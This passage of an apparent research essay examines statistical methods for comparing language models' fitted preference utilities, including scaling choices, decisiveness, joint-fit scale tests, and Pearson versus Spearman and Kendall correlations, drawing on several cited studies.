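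For k models, the variance between them on one outcome is the mean of their squared utilities minus the square of their mean utility. Averaged over the outcomes, the first part is 1. The second is the mean square of the consensus vector, which equals the sum of all k² correlations divided by k². Of these correlations, k are between a model and itself and equal 1, and the other k(k − 1) have a mean of r̄. So

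average variance between models = 1 − (k + k(k − 1)r̄)/k² = (1 − 1/k)(1 − r̄)

For five models, the average variance is 0.56 if r̄ is 0.3 and 0.08 if r̄ is 0.9. (Dividing by k − 1 instead of k when computing each variance gives 1 − r̄.) Mazeika and colleagues plot a closely related quantity, the average standard deviation among a model and its four neighbours in MMLU score.

If a paper z-scores its vectors, then rising correlations, shrinking distances and falling variance between models are all the same finding. The variances of individual outcomes add information, because the mean correlation r̄ determines only their average. For example, they can show that models agree about money but disagree about animals.

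### What scaling discards

The vectors K and L both become (1.22, 0, −1.22) after z-scoring, even though the first model chooses its top outcome over its bottom one 88 percent of the time and the second does so 99.8 percent of the time. Between neighbouring outcomes, the models choose the higher-ranked one 73 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. Treating the z-scores as Bradley-Terry scores would give a prediction of 92 percent for the top outcome against the bottom one, which is wrong for both models.

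Discarding decisiveness makes it easier to compare how two models rank and space outcomes. But a researcher who wants to know whether one model could stand in for another needs that information, because a model that picks the worse of two outcomes 12 percent of the time is a poor substitute for one that almost never does.

Decisiveness is sometimes the main object of study. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when researchers implant beliefs in a model by training it on synthetic documents. Researchers usually apply this training to the finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the model's earlier, pre-trained version and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, which they call grafting. They wanted to know which method does less damage to the model's other preferences. They argue that training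 may legitimately change what a model prefers, but that making its preferences less consistent is a separate kind of damage.

They therefore needed a unit that scaling would not remove. For each model, they collected 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and fitted a Thurstonian model with every σ fixed at 1. From the fitted probabilities they computed what they call μ-decisiveness, the average of |2P(x over y) − 1| over all 124,750 pairs. It is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all items and 1 for a model that always chooses the same item from any given pair. They report it as a percentage.

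| Model | Before training | Documents applied to the chat model | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

At a value of 65.3, the favoured item in an average pair wins about 83 percent of the time, and at 33.4 it wins about 67 percent. If Nutter and colleagues had compared only z-scored utilities, every model in the table would have had the same spread, and they would have missed this drop. Their confidence intervals do not correct for order effects, so part of the drop could come from a stronger preference for one answer letter rather than weaker preferences between items.

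Decisiveness and the standard deviation of the utilities carry much the same information. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed over the items, with a standard deviation of s when σ is 1, then μ-decisiveness equals (2/π)·arctan(s). On that assumption, training reduced s from about 1.6 to 0.6 for the chat version of Qwen3-14B and from about 4.1 to 0.8 for the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B. Decisiveness is safer to report for capable models because, as s grows, the probabilities approach 100 percent and decisiveness levels off, so a small error in the probabilities becomes a large error in s. Decisiveness also depends only on choice probabilities, so it can be compared between models even when σ is free and the unit of μ is arbitrary.

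### Scaling up noise

Variance scaling gives every model's utilities the same spread, even when they are mostly noise. For example, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a respondent that answers at random, and its utilities correctly predicted only 50.3 percent of held-out choices. Its average confidence, the average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome of a pair, was 58.7 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for GPT-4o.

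A confidence of 58.7 percent is what chance produces, though it may look like a weak set of preferences. If we toss a fair coin 20 times, the more frequent side comes up 58.8 percent of the time on average. So when researchers collect 20 answers per pair, the lowest average confidence they should expect is about 59 percent, not 50.

The random respondent's fitted utilities also vary. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, and the respondent answers each pair 20 times. A Bradley-Terry fit to that many coin tosses gives scores with a standard deviation of roughly 0.075. Z-scoring multiplies them by about 13, which gives the vector the same mean and spread as GPT-4o's. The two would then have equal weight in a consensus vector.

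Raw scores mislead in a different way. Models that answer at random all have scores near zero, so they look like a tight cluster. Z-scoring breaks up this false cluster, since random vectors are nearly uncorrelated, but it also makes a random respondent look like a model with strong and unusual preferences. Held-out accuracy can distinguish random answers from real preferences, so an analyst should check it before z-scoring. Most weak models fall between GPT-4o and a random respondent, with some real preferences and a lot of noise, and a correction for reliability handles them better than a cutoff does.

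### Why the raw unit is unreliable too

The noise in a model's choices affects the original unit of its Bradley-Terry scores, but so do several other things, especially if the model is decisive. Leaving the scores in that unit therefore isn't necessarily better, even though scaling discards information.

Unanimous choices are the main problem, because they can make a gap infinite unless the analyst adds a correction. A common one is to add half a count to each side. If a model chooses x over y in all 20 answers, the analyst counts 20.5 wins for x and 0.5 for y. The gap then depends on how often we asked:

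| Unanimous answers | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstonian gap with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ln(20.5/0.5) = 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 200 | ln(200.5/0.5) = 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | ln(2000.5/0.5) = 8.3 | 4.9 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. Twenty unanimous answers are compatible with any true probability above about 86 percent, and therefore with any Bradley-Terry gap above 1.8. The figure of 3.7 comes from the correction.

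A penalty on large scores has the same effect. With a standard normal prior on each of the two scores, 20 unanimous answers give a gap of 2.65. If the prior's variance is 10 instead of 1, the gap is 4.5. In a full fit, other comparisons help determine each score, and asking mostly about close pairs makes unanimity less common. But the penalty's influence still shrinks as the data grow, and the amount of data can vary a lot within one study. Zhou and Ackerman used between 3,542 and 13,572 answers to fit each combination of model and domain.

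A related problem arises in surveys of people. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data*, a working paper on transport surveys, reports that questions in which one option dominates the others affect the estimated scale and may therefore bias the other estimates. A choice between a kayak and a devastated Earth is one such question. Including many such pairs for one model and few for another could make the two models' units differ.

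The sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, directly changes the unit of the fitted utilities. To answer with a single token, a model assigns each possible token a number called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that this formula is exactly the conditional logit model from economics, so the logits of the answer labels can serve as utilities. The log odds of answering A rather than B equal the difference between their logits divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log odds for every question. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the fitted utilities diverge.

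A preference for one answer letter has the opposite effect. Suppose the content of a question favours x by 2 in log odds and the letter A adds another 2. The model then chooses x 98.2 percent of the time when it is option A and 50 percent of the time when it is option B. The average is 74.1 percent, or log odds of only 1.05. Averaging the probabilities over the two orders removes the bias toward a letter but compresses the scale. An analyst with access to the logits can avoid this compression by averaging the log odds, 4 and 0, which recovers the content effect of 2.

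The way a study counts invalid answers also affects the scale of the utilities. Zhou and Ackerman count each answer they can't parse as half a vote for each option. If a model chooses x in 95 percent of its valid answers but a fifth of all its answers are invalid, the recorded share is 86 percent, and the log odds fall from 2.9 to 1.8. Z-scoring removes most of this effect when the rate of invalid answers is similar across outcomes. It can't correct for a model that refuses mainly when the outcomes involve death, because then only part of the utility vector shrinks.

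In Nutter and colleagues' data on beliefs, the measurement method changed the scale of the results but left the pattern intact. They estimated how strongly models believed that various people, companies and objects were real, once from token probabilities and once from sampled answers. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974 over 72 combinations of model, training stage, method and type of entity. But sampling generally gave larger gaps between real and invented entities, by 19.4 percentage points for the grafted Qwen3-14B. If two papers measured beliefs differently, a comparison of their raw gaps could easily reflect this kind of difference.

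### Converting between choice models

Part of the difference in unit is a convention that an analyst can remove by conversion. A Bradley-Terry score is about 1.2 times the corresponding Thurstonian utility with σ fixed at 1. The factor grows as the preference gets stronger, because the logistic curve approaches 0 and 1 more slowly than the normal one. It is 1.13 for pairs near 50 percent, 1.20 at 88 percent, 1.27 at 95 percent and 1.40 at 99 percent, so no single factor works for nearly unanimous pairs.

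When σ is free, the means alone don't determine how often one outcome beats another. Against an outcome whose utility is always 0, an outcome with μ = 4 and σ = 2 wins with probability Φ(4/2), or 97.7 percent. An outcome with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has half the mean but wins with the same probability, Φ(2/1).

Anyone who rescales the means of such a fit must therefore rescale the standard deviations too. If two outcomes have means of 4 and 0, and both have σ = 2, the first wins 92.1 percent of the time, but halving only the means would reduce this to 76.0 percent. If the analyst also rescales the σs, z-scoring a free-σ fit loses nothing, and the typical σ after scaling measures how noisy the model is relative to the spread of its utilities.

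Free variances also cause a problem within a single vector. The two outcomes above, with μ = 4 and μ = 2, are hard to tell apart unless the data include opponents whose utilities vary. Even against an opponent with a mean of 0 and σ = 1, they win 96.3 and 92.1 percent of the time, a difference too small to detect reliably with 20 answers. Two fits to nearly the same choices could therefore put an outcome at quite different places on the scale. Variance scaling can't correct this because it divides all entries by the same number, and the problem also affects Pearson correlation. Fixing σ at 1, as Nutter and colleagues did, avoids the problem but requires a stronger assumption about the noise.

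### Range scaling

Some analysts set each model's lowest utility to 0 and its highest to 1. This is easy to explain, but it makes the unit depend on the two most extreme outcomes, and the choices often constrain those utilities least.

Suppose two models have identical utilities for 499 of 500 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 3. The last outcome, a catastrophe, has a utility of −6 for one model and −12 for the other, perhaps only because the two fits used different penalties. Range scaling divides the first model's utilities by 9 and the second's by 15, so the same gap between two ordinary outcomes becomes 67 percent larger in the first model than in the second. Variance scaling divides by the standard deviations, about 1.03 and 1.13, so the gaps differ by only roughly 10 percent.

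### A joint fit with a relative scale

An analyst can also estimate how the two models' units are related instead of choosing a unit for each model separately. To do this, the analyst fits a single set of scores to both models' choices, with one added parameter λ for the second model's scale relative to the first's. The log odds of choosing x over y are then s(x) − s(y) for the first model and λ(s(x) − s(y)) for the second. For K and L, λ would be 3, and the joint fit would reproduce every choice probability of both models.

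Researchers use the Swait–Louviere test to check whether such a joint fit is good enough. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, applied it to a travel survey. They asked whether people's preferences change when the name of an option, such as "bus" or "taxi", appears as a heading rather than as one attribute among others. To compare two versions of the survey, they fixed the scale of one data set at 1, estimated the scale of the other, and tested whether the remaining parameters were equal. They found no statistically significant difference.

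The test compares two log likelihoods, which measure how well a model fits the data. LL(joint) comes from the fit with shared scores and a free λ, and LL(separate) is the sum from two independent fits. The statistic is

LR = −2(LL(joint) − LL(separate))

If the two models have the same preferences up to scale, LR follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters in the separate fits minus the number in the joint fit. With n outcomes, the two separate Bradley-Terry fits have 2(n − 1) free scores in total, and the joint fit has n − 1 scores plus λ. The difference is n − 2, or 498 for 500 outcomes.

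The same method works for more than two sets of choices. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* used it to check whether people's preferences stayed stable from the first part of a long survey to the last. The analysis let the scale differ between parts because tired respondents may answer more randomly even if their preferences haven't changed.

If the test doesn't reject equal preferences, a second test can check whether the models differ in decisiveness by comparing the joint fit with one in which λ is fixed at 1. If the first test rejects equal preferences, the second is meaningless, because no single number relates the two vectors. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe in which the test rejected equal preferences between the countries (chi-squared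 44.47, p < 0.01). This confounded any test for a difference in scale, and the researchers analysed each country separately.

For language models, the test will usually reject equality. Suppose two models' Bradley-Terry scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.99. With about 180,000 answers from each model, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the test statistic would typically be well over 1,000, while the 5 percent threshold is about 550. The test would reject equality for two models that almost anyone would call alike. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a misspecified fit depends on which pairs the data contain, so if the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, the test can also reject equality because the two models answered different pairs. The test is more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a change of prompt or a round of fine-tuning altered a model's preferences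 or only its noise, if both versions answer the same pairs.

Even a perfect joint fit does not settle what λ means. Some consumer researchers have argued that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is a pure scale effect, which *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* explains as some people choosing more randomly than others while having the same tastes. But choices determine only the ratio of preference strength to noise, so a λ of 3 is equally compatible with a second model that has the same noise as the first and preferences three times as strong.

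### The case for equal variance

Philosophers have debated how to choose the unit when someone is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to take the action with the highest expected value across the theories. Each theory has its own unit, so the person has to put them on a common scale first. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively argue for giving every theory the same variance. They start from a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories a person finds equally credible should have equal influence on that person's decisions.

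They argue that range scaling violates this principle. They imagine Sophie, who has 1 percent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie then shouldn't lie even to a murderer who has come for her family. The first theory dominates because it puts almost every action at one end or the other of its range, while the second puts most actions close together in the middle. Equalizing the variance reduces this advantage.

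They also give two formal arguments. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on decisions, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory, which assigns every option the original theory's mean. The squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, which is n times the variance for n options, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

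The second argument uses the idea of voting power. A tiny increase in a person's credence in one theory will occasionally change a decision, and that theory assigns a value to the improvement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that equal variance is the only normalization that makes the expected improvement, measured on the normalized scale, the same for every theory.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that both arguments depend on choices a critic can reject. The first uses ordinary Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median, and if it is the largest single difference, the argument supports range scaling. If the second argument counts only how often a theory changes the decision, and not how much the theory gains, it supports equalizing the average absolute difference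 between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider variance the most natural result in both cases. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by contrast, describes five normalization methods as natural, including range scaling.

A more practical difficulty is that variance depends on which options are included and how much weight each gets. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the decision-maker's prior probabilities. In a comparison of language models, the researcher's list of outcomes determines the weights. Adding fifty environmental policies to the list raises the variance of a model with strong views on the environment, and scaling then shrinks all its other utilities. Adding near-copies of existing outcomes can have the same effect, although it leaves the range of utilities almost unchanged.

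They also distinguish between scaling once over all decisions and scaling separately within each decision. The second approach can produce cycles, in which a person should choose a over b, b over c and c over a. It also prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. This last objection also applies to z-scoring a model's utilities separately for each topic. A model that is nearly indifferent between religions but has strong preferences about animals would have the same spread of utilities in both topics after scaling.

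A method that divides by a measure of spread can't scale a theory that ranks all options equally, because the spread is zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a theory unscaled, since it has no effect on decisions anyway. That exception doesn't help with fitted utilities, because sampling noise keeps the variance above zero even for a respondent that answers at random. The analyst has to set a variance threshold instead.

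The most basic objection is that fairness is owed to people, and "one cannot be unfair to a theory". On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that normalization could have three aims: describing how theories really compare, limiting the influence of extreme theories, or providing a common scale where no true comparison exists. They think equal say clearly matters for the last two, but they disagree among themselves about whether it matters for the first. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* recommends equal variance specifically for theories that can't be compared with one another.

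This is a good reason to z-score vectors before building a consensus vector, because the analyst has to decide how much each model should count, and equal weight is a sensible default. It doesn't support the claim that the models' preferences are equally strong. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, finds apparently fatal flaws in the general methods others have proposed for comparing value across theories, and would compare theories only where they share enough content to provide a common standard. For language models, the equivalent would be setting the unit by a gap that both models value equally, such as the gap between saving one life and saving none. But the analyst can't infer from the models' choices that they value it equally, and would have to assume it.

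Rescaling cannot show that two models care equally strongly about the outcomes. Z-scoring gives every utility vector the same spread, however strong the model's preferences are. When utilities are measured in units of choice noise, a wider spread can mean either stronger preferences or more consistent answers. Evidence about strength would have to come from something other than choices, such as how much effort a model puts into bringing about an outcome, although Zhou and Ackerman's writing tests found no reliable link between effort and preference.

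## Choosing between Pearson, rank correlations and direct comparison of choices

The Pearson correlation is unaffected by the arbitrary zero and unit of the fitted utilities but still depends on their spacing, whereas rank correlations use only the order of the outcomes. An analyst can also compare the two models' choices directly. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models, mostly because they weight pairs of outcomes differently.

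### What each coefficient counts

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks. The analyst replaces each utility with its position in the order, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and correlates the positions. If there are no ties, the result equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between outcome i's two ranks. Because the formula squares these differences, one outcome that moves ten places counts as much as a hundred outcomes that move one place each.

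Kendall's correlation, written τ, counts pairs of outcomes. If C is the number of pairs that both models order alike and D is the number they order oppositely, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is the share of outcome pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. A τ of 0.6, for example, means that the models agree on 80 percent of pairs and disagree on 20 percent. Kendall's τ is the coefficient closest to the original data, because a researcher could ask both models to choose between the outcomes in each pair.

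Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, writes τ as a cosine similarity. Each vector becomes a list with one entry per pair of outcomes, which is +1 if the first outcome has the higher utility, −1 if it has the lower, and 0 if they are tied. The Pearson correlation has the same form. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the deviations of uᵢ and vᵢ from their means, then

Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ) = nΣaᵢbᵢ

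where the sum on the left runs over all pairs. So the Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two lists of utility gaps, and Spearman's is the cosine similarity between two lists of rank gaps. Pearson gives most weight to pairs with large utility gaps, Spearman to pairs far apart in the order, and Kendall gives every pair the same weight.

The coefficients also run on different scales. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give the conversions for normally distributed variables:

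ρ = (6/π)·arcsin(r/2) and τ = (2/π)·arcsin(r)

For jointly normal utilities, a Pearson correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.79 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.59. A paper that reports a τ of 0.59 may therefore have found as much agreement as one that reports an r of 0.80. Spearman and Pearson never differ by more than 0.02 for such utilities, so a larger difference suggests an unusual distribution, and the analyst should look at a scatterplot.

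### Shared catastrophes and shuffled trifles

Suppose two models have the Bradley-Terry scores A = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −10) and B = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, −10). They rank the first five outcomes in opposite orders and agree only that the sixth is far worse than the rest. Their Pearson correlation is 0.79, which most readers would take for strong agreement, but Spearman's ρ is −0.14 and Kendall's τ is −0.33.

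The gaps explain the difference. Of the 15 pairs, the ten with only ordinary outcomes contribute −50 to the sum of products, and the five that include the catastrophe contribute +490. In Kendall's τ, the ten ordinary pairs contribute −10 and the five catastrophe pairs contribute +5.

The Pearson correlation also depends on how low the catastrophe's score is, which is hard to determine from the models' choices. If the score were −20 for both models, the correlation would be 0.94, although both would still reject the catastrophe in practically every comparison. If the score were −5, the correlation would be 0.35.

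A few disasters that both models rate very low can raise the Pearson correlation, even in a long list of outcomes. Suppose two models have unrelated preferences over 495 ordinary outcomes, and both place five disasters ten standard deviations below the average of the rest. The Pearson correlation over all 500 is 0.50, while Spearman's ρ is about 0.03 and Kendall's τ is about 0.02.

Rank correlations can also make two models look less alike than they are. For example, two models might have utilities E = (10, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −10) and F = (10, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, −10). Both strongly prefer the first outcome, strongly reject the last, and are almost indifferent between the five in the middle. The largest gap among those five is 0.4, which means choosing one outcome over the other 60 percent of the time. Sampling noise alone could reverse preferences this weak. The Pearson correlation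 is 0.999, but Spearman's ρ is 0.29 and Kendall's τ is 0.05, because the models disagree on the order of all ten pairs within the middle group, out of 21 pairs in total.

This problem also gets worse as the list gets longer. If 450 of 500 outcomes are minor ones that each model values equally, 81 percent of all pairs consist of two minor outcomes, and their order is random noise. Even if the two models agree perfectly about everything else, we should expect a τ of only 0.19 and a ρ of 0.27.

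Vigna found this pattern when comparing measures of page importance on English Wikipedia. Ranking pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages, produces similar top 20 lists, but τ over the whole encyclopedia is only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, it falls to 0.31. Vigna attributes the low overall figure to noise among the millions of unimportant pages. Another pair of measures had a τ of 0.92 even though their top 20 lists had no pages in common.

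Outcome lists for language models can have both problems, because they range from devastated planets to kayaks. If the Pearson correlation is much higher than the rank correlations, the models may agree only about disasters, as A and B do, or disagree only about trifles, as E and F do. None of the three coefficients can distinguish these cases, because they all ignore the unit of utility. Dividing A's and B's utilities by ten would make both models nearly indifferent where they now firmly disagree, but it wouldn't change any of the coefficients.

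### The case for ranks

Ranks don't require the assumed shape of the noise to be right, as long as the noise is symmetric. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the values of σ, so an analyst can still use the order of the means even if free variances may have distorted the spacing between them.

How much wrong spacing distorts the Pearson correlation depends on which utilities are affected. Cubing normally distributed utilities distorts their spacing severely, yet the cubes still have a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the originals. Replacing logistic noise with normal noise changes the spacing far less. So an error in the noise assumption will rarely make similar models look unrelated, unless it affects the few extreme outcomes that dominate the correlation.

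Ranks help most with those extremes. De Winter and colleagues found that Pearson correlations vary less from sample to sample than Spearman's when the data have light tails, but more when the tails are heavy. In their simulations and survey data, choosing Spearman's could reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by about 20 percent. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) reports that Spearman's and Kendall's correlations both resist even the worst possible outliers when these make up 1 percent of the data, or 5 outcomes in a list of 500. At 5 percent, or 25 outcomes, the outliers have an appreciable effect on both, though a smaller one on Kendall's.

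Ranks may also be more stable when the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved. They used these curves to compute exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiments for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the published code and suspected that the models were misreading the question. The prompt presents the outcomes as observations about the world, so a model might treat it as a choice between two pieces of news, without assuming that the people in the other option would die. When each option also stated what would happen to the people in the other one, both models showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.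 Nostalgebraist concluded that the utilities are coherent within one framing and may keep some of their order across framings, but their magnitudes are not stable.

Mazeika replied that the prompt was meant to describe news relative to a baseline, so spelling out the alternative describes different states of the world, which shouldn't be expected to have the same utilities. Mazeika also said that other wording changes, including adding that the people "would otherwise die", had little effect, and that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. nostalgebraist responded that if the utilities describe news, they don't measure the value of a life in the ordinary sense, and so don't support the alarming reading of the exchange rates.

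The two disagree about what the original numbers mean, but both accept that a reasonable change to the procedure can change them a lot. This doesn't clearly favor rank correlations. If rewording shrinks all gaps between countries by the same factor, both the Pearson and the rank correlations within that set of outcomes stay the same. If the outcomes also differ in the number of people, changing the exchange rate changes their order. For example, at a rate of ten to one, the model prefers saving one Japanese person to saving five Americans, and at two to one it prefers the reverse. The order of the countries may still hold when the number of people is the same.

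Some other preferences changed direction too. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-4o-mini preferred receiving $30 to a person being saved from terminal illness 68 percent of the time, but almost never did so with the new wording. Mazeika couldn't reproduce the 68 percent and found that the model nearly always chose to save the person. When nostalgebraist repeated the test, the direction of the preference varied. Whichever measure an analyst uses, two models' utilities are comparable only if both models answered questions with the same wording.

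### The case for magnitudes

Ranks don't show how much better one outcome is than another, and many decisions depend on that. Suppose two models rank a cure, no change and a pandemic in that order, with utilities of (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −100). Their rank correlations are 1. If the utilities also govern choices under risk, a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the cure and a 10 percent chance of the pandemic is worth 0.8 to the first model, which should accept it, and −9.1 to the second, which should refuse. The Pearson correlation is 0.87, which reflects the difference only slightly.

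A similar case arises with reward functions, which assign a number to each step an artificial agent can take. The agent learns a policy, or rule for acting, that maximizes the total. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. If the agent always moves where it intends, both lead to the same best route. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4. A test that only checked the agent's route in the version without slips would wrongly treat the two reward functions as equivalent.

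*On Correlation Coefficients* (2024) makes this objection more generally, arguing that two variables can become more or less closely related while only the Pearson correlation changes.

Trade-offs also depend on magnitudes, although with a detailed enough list we can read them from the order of the outcomes, as in the example of one and five lives. Most lists contain each outcome only once, so we can't tell from the ranks how much of one good a model would give up for another.

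The strength of this case depends on whether the spacing between fitted utilities is meaningful. The lottery experiments of Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it is for capable models, at least roughly. There is little evidence of this for weaker models, or for catastrophes that lose every comparison. I would therefore report both a Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ for every pair of models. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) recommends reporting both when linear agreement and correct ordering are important.

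### Giving more weight to the top

Some rank measures give extra weight to the top of the list, which reduces the noise from unimportant outcomes. Vigna's version of Kendall's τ can weight each pair of outcomes according to their ranks. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) surveys several similar modifications of Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients.

Search engine researchers often use rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two lists at every depth. Let A(d) be the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common. Then

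RBO = (1 − p)·(A(1) + pA(2) + p²A(3) + …)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths receive 65 percent of the weight. The measure also works when the lists contain different items, but it never falls below zero, so it can't distinguish opposite preferences from unrelated ones.

A top-weighted measure does not capture whether two models agree about what is worst, which is often more important when comparing values. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, then pursues C, the outcome the user likes least. An analyst who uses a top-weighted measure should also compute it on the reversed lists and report a measure that covers the whole order.

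### Ties and neutral answers

Fitted utilities are real numbers, so they hardly ever tie exactly. Ties become common when an analyst ranks outcomes by their share of wins, rounds the utilities, or lets models report no preference.

Kendall's original formula, now called τ-a, divides by the number of all pairs, so even two identical vectors score below 1 if they contain ties. The usual alternative is τ-b:

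τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first vector and T₂ the number tied only in the second. Two identical vectors then score 1, unless all their entries are equal.

But τ-b doesn't count it as agreement when both vectors tie the same pair. Deutsch and colleagues, who study automatic scoring of translations, give an example in which a human rates six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric is wrong on one of the 15 pairs. The second is wrong on six, because it separates all the translations that the human rated equal. Yet their τ-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose using the percentage of all pairs on which the human and the metric agree, including pairs that both tie. This gives 93 percent for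 the first metric and 60 percent for the second.

Whether a shared tie should count as agreement depends on what the tie means. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, distinguish ties that reflect real equality from ties that reflect ignorance of the true order. A language model that says two outcomes are equally good is stating a preference, and a second model that says the same agrees with it. But if a model is tied because it chose each outcome in ten of 20 answers, it may have a slight preference that the data can't reveal. For ties of this second kind, Corsi and Urbano follow the statistical tradition. If one list is a fixed reference, they average over all possible ways of breaking the ties. Otherwise, they correct for the lost information as τ-b does.

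Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order is worse than either method. It puts tied items in the same order in both lists, which Corsi and Urbano show inflates similarity. The Kendall distance function in the package choix breaks ties by position in the list. If two models were indifferent between all outcomes, it would return a distance of zero. It would also return zero if only one model were indifferent and the other's ranking happened to match the list's order.

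Neutral answers can change a reported correlation far more than the choice of coefficient. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 language models over 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values it prioritizes, and revealed preferences by having the model choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflict. It then ranked the values separately from each set of choices and computed Spearman's ρ between the two rankings.

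They ran the comparison under three conditions:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Result | Spearman correlation between ρ and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | ρ varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.2 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | ρ rises for many models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | ρ near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

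The last column covers the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A researcher who used only the second condition would conclude that more capable models act more consistently with their stated values, but neither of the other conditions shows this trend. Even in the second condition, the Pearson correlation with capability is 0.42 and not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

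Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings because keeping them would have produced many ties. They attribute the rise in the second condition to the removal of weak comparisons, which become arbitrary preferences under forced choice. This explanation fits the example of E and F, where near-indifferent pairs lower the rank correlation.

The drop in the third condition is harder to interpret. When neutral answers were allowed, models gave them to between 48 and 100 percent of the stated-preference questions, and some gave them in nearly all of the dilemmas. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral about 90 percent of them, only 12 comparisons remain, but connecting 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. A ρ near zero may then reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between the model's stated preferences and its choices. A model could also be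 neutral about the same values in both settings, a form of consistency that ρ doesn't measure. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that such comparisons should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

If a model is neutral every time, all its values are equal and the correlation is undefined. Deutsch and colleagues warn that researchers usually leave such cases out when averaging, which can raise the average because it removes the hard cases. Reporting the share of neutral answers with every correlation would let readers judge how much this matters.

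### Comparing choices directly

Choice probabilities have a natural zero and unit, so an analyst can compare them without normalizing. If both models answered the same pairs, the analyst can compare the observed shares of answers. If they didn't, the analyst can compare the probabilities that each fit predicts. Observed shares are preferable because they involve no choice model, but researchers have to plan to ask both models the same pairs. If the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues selected pairs purely at random for each model, two models would share only about 640 of their 8,965 pairs.

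A simple measure is the average absolute difference between the two models' probabilities. For A and B it is 46 percentage points, and for E and F it is 5. It distinguishes the two cases that the correlations could not, because it depends on whether the disagreements are firm or close to indifference.

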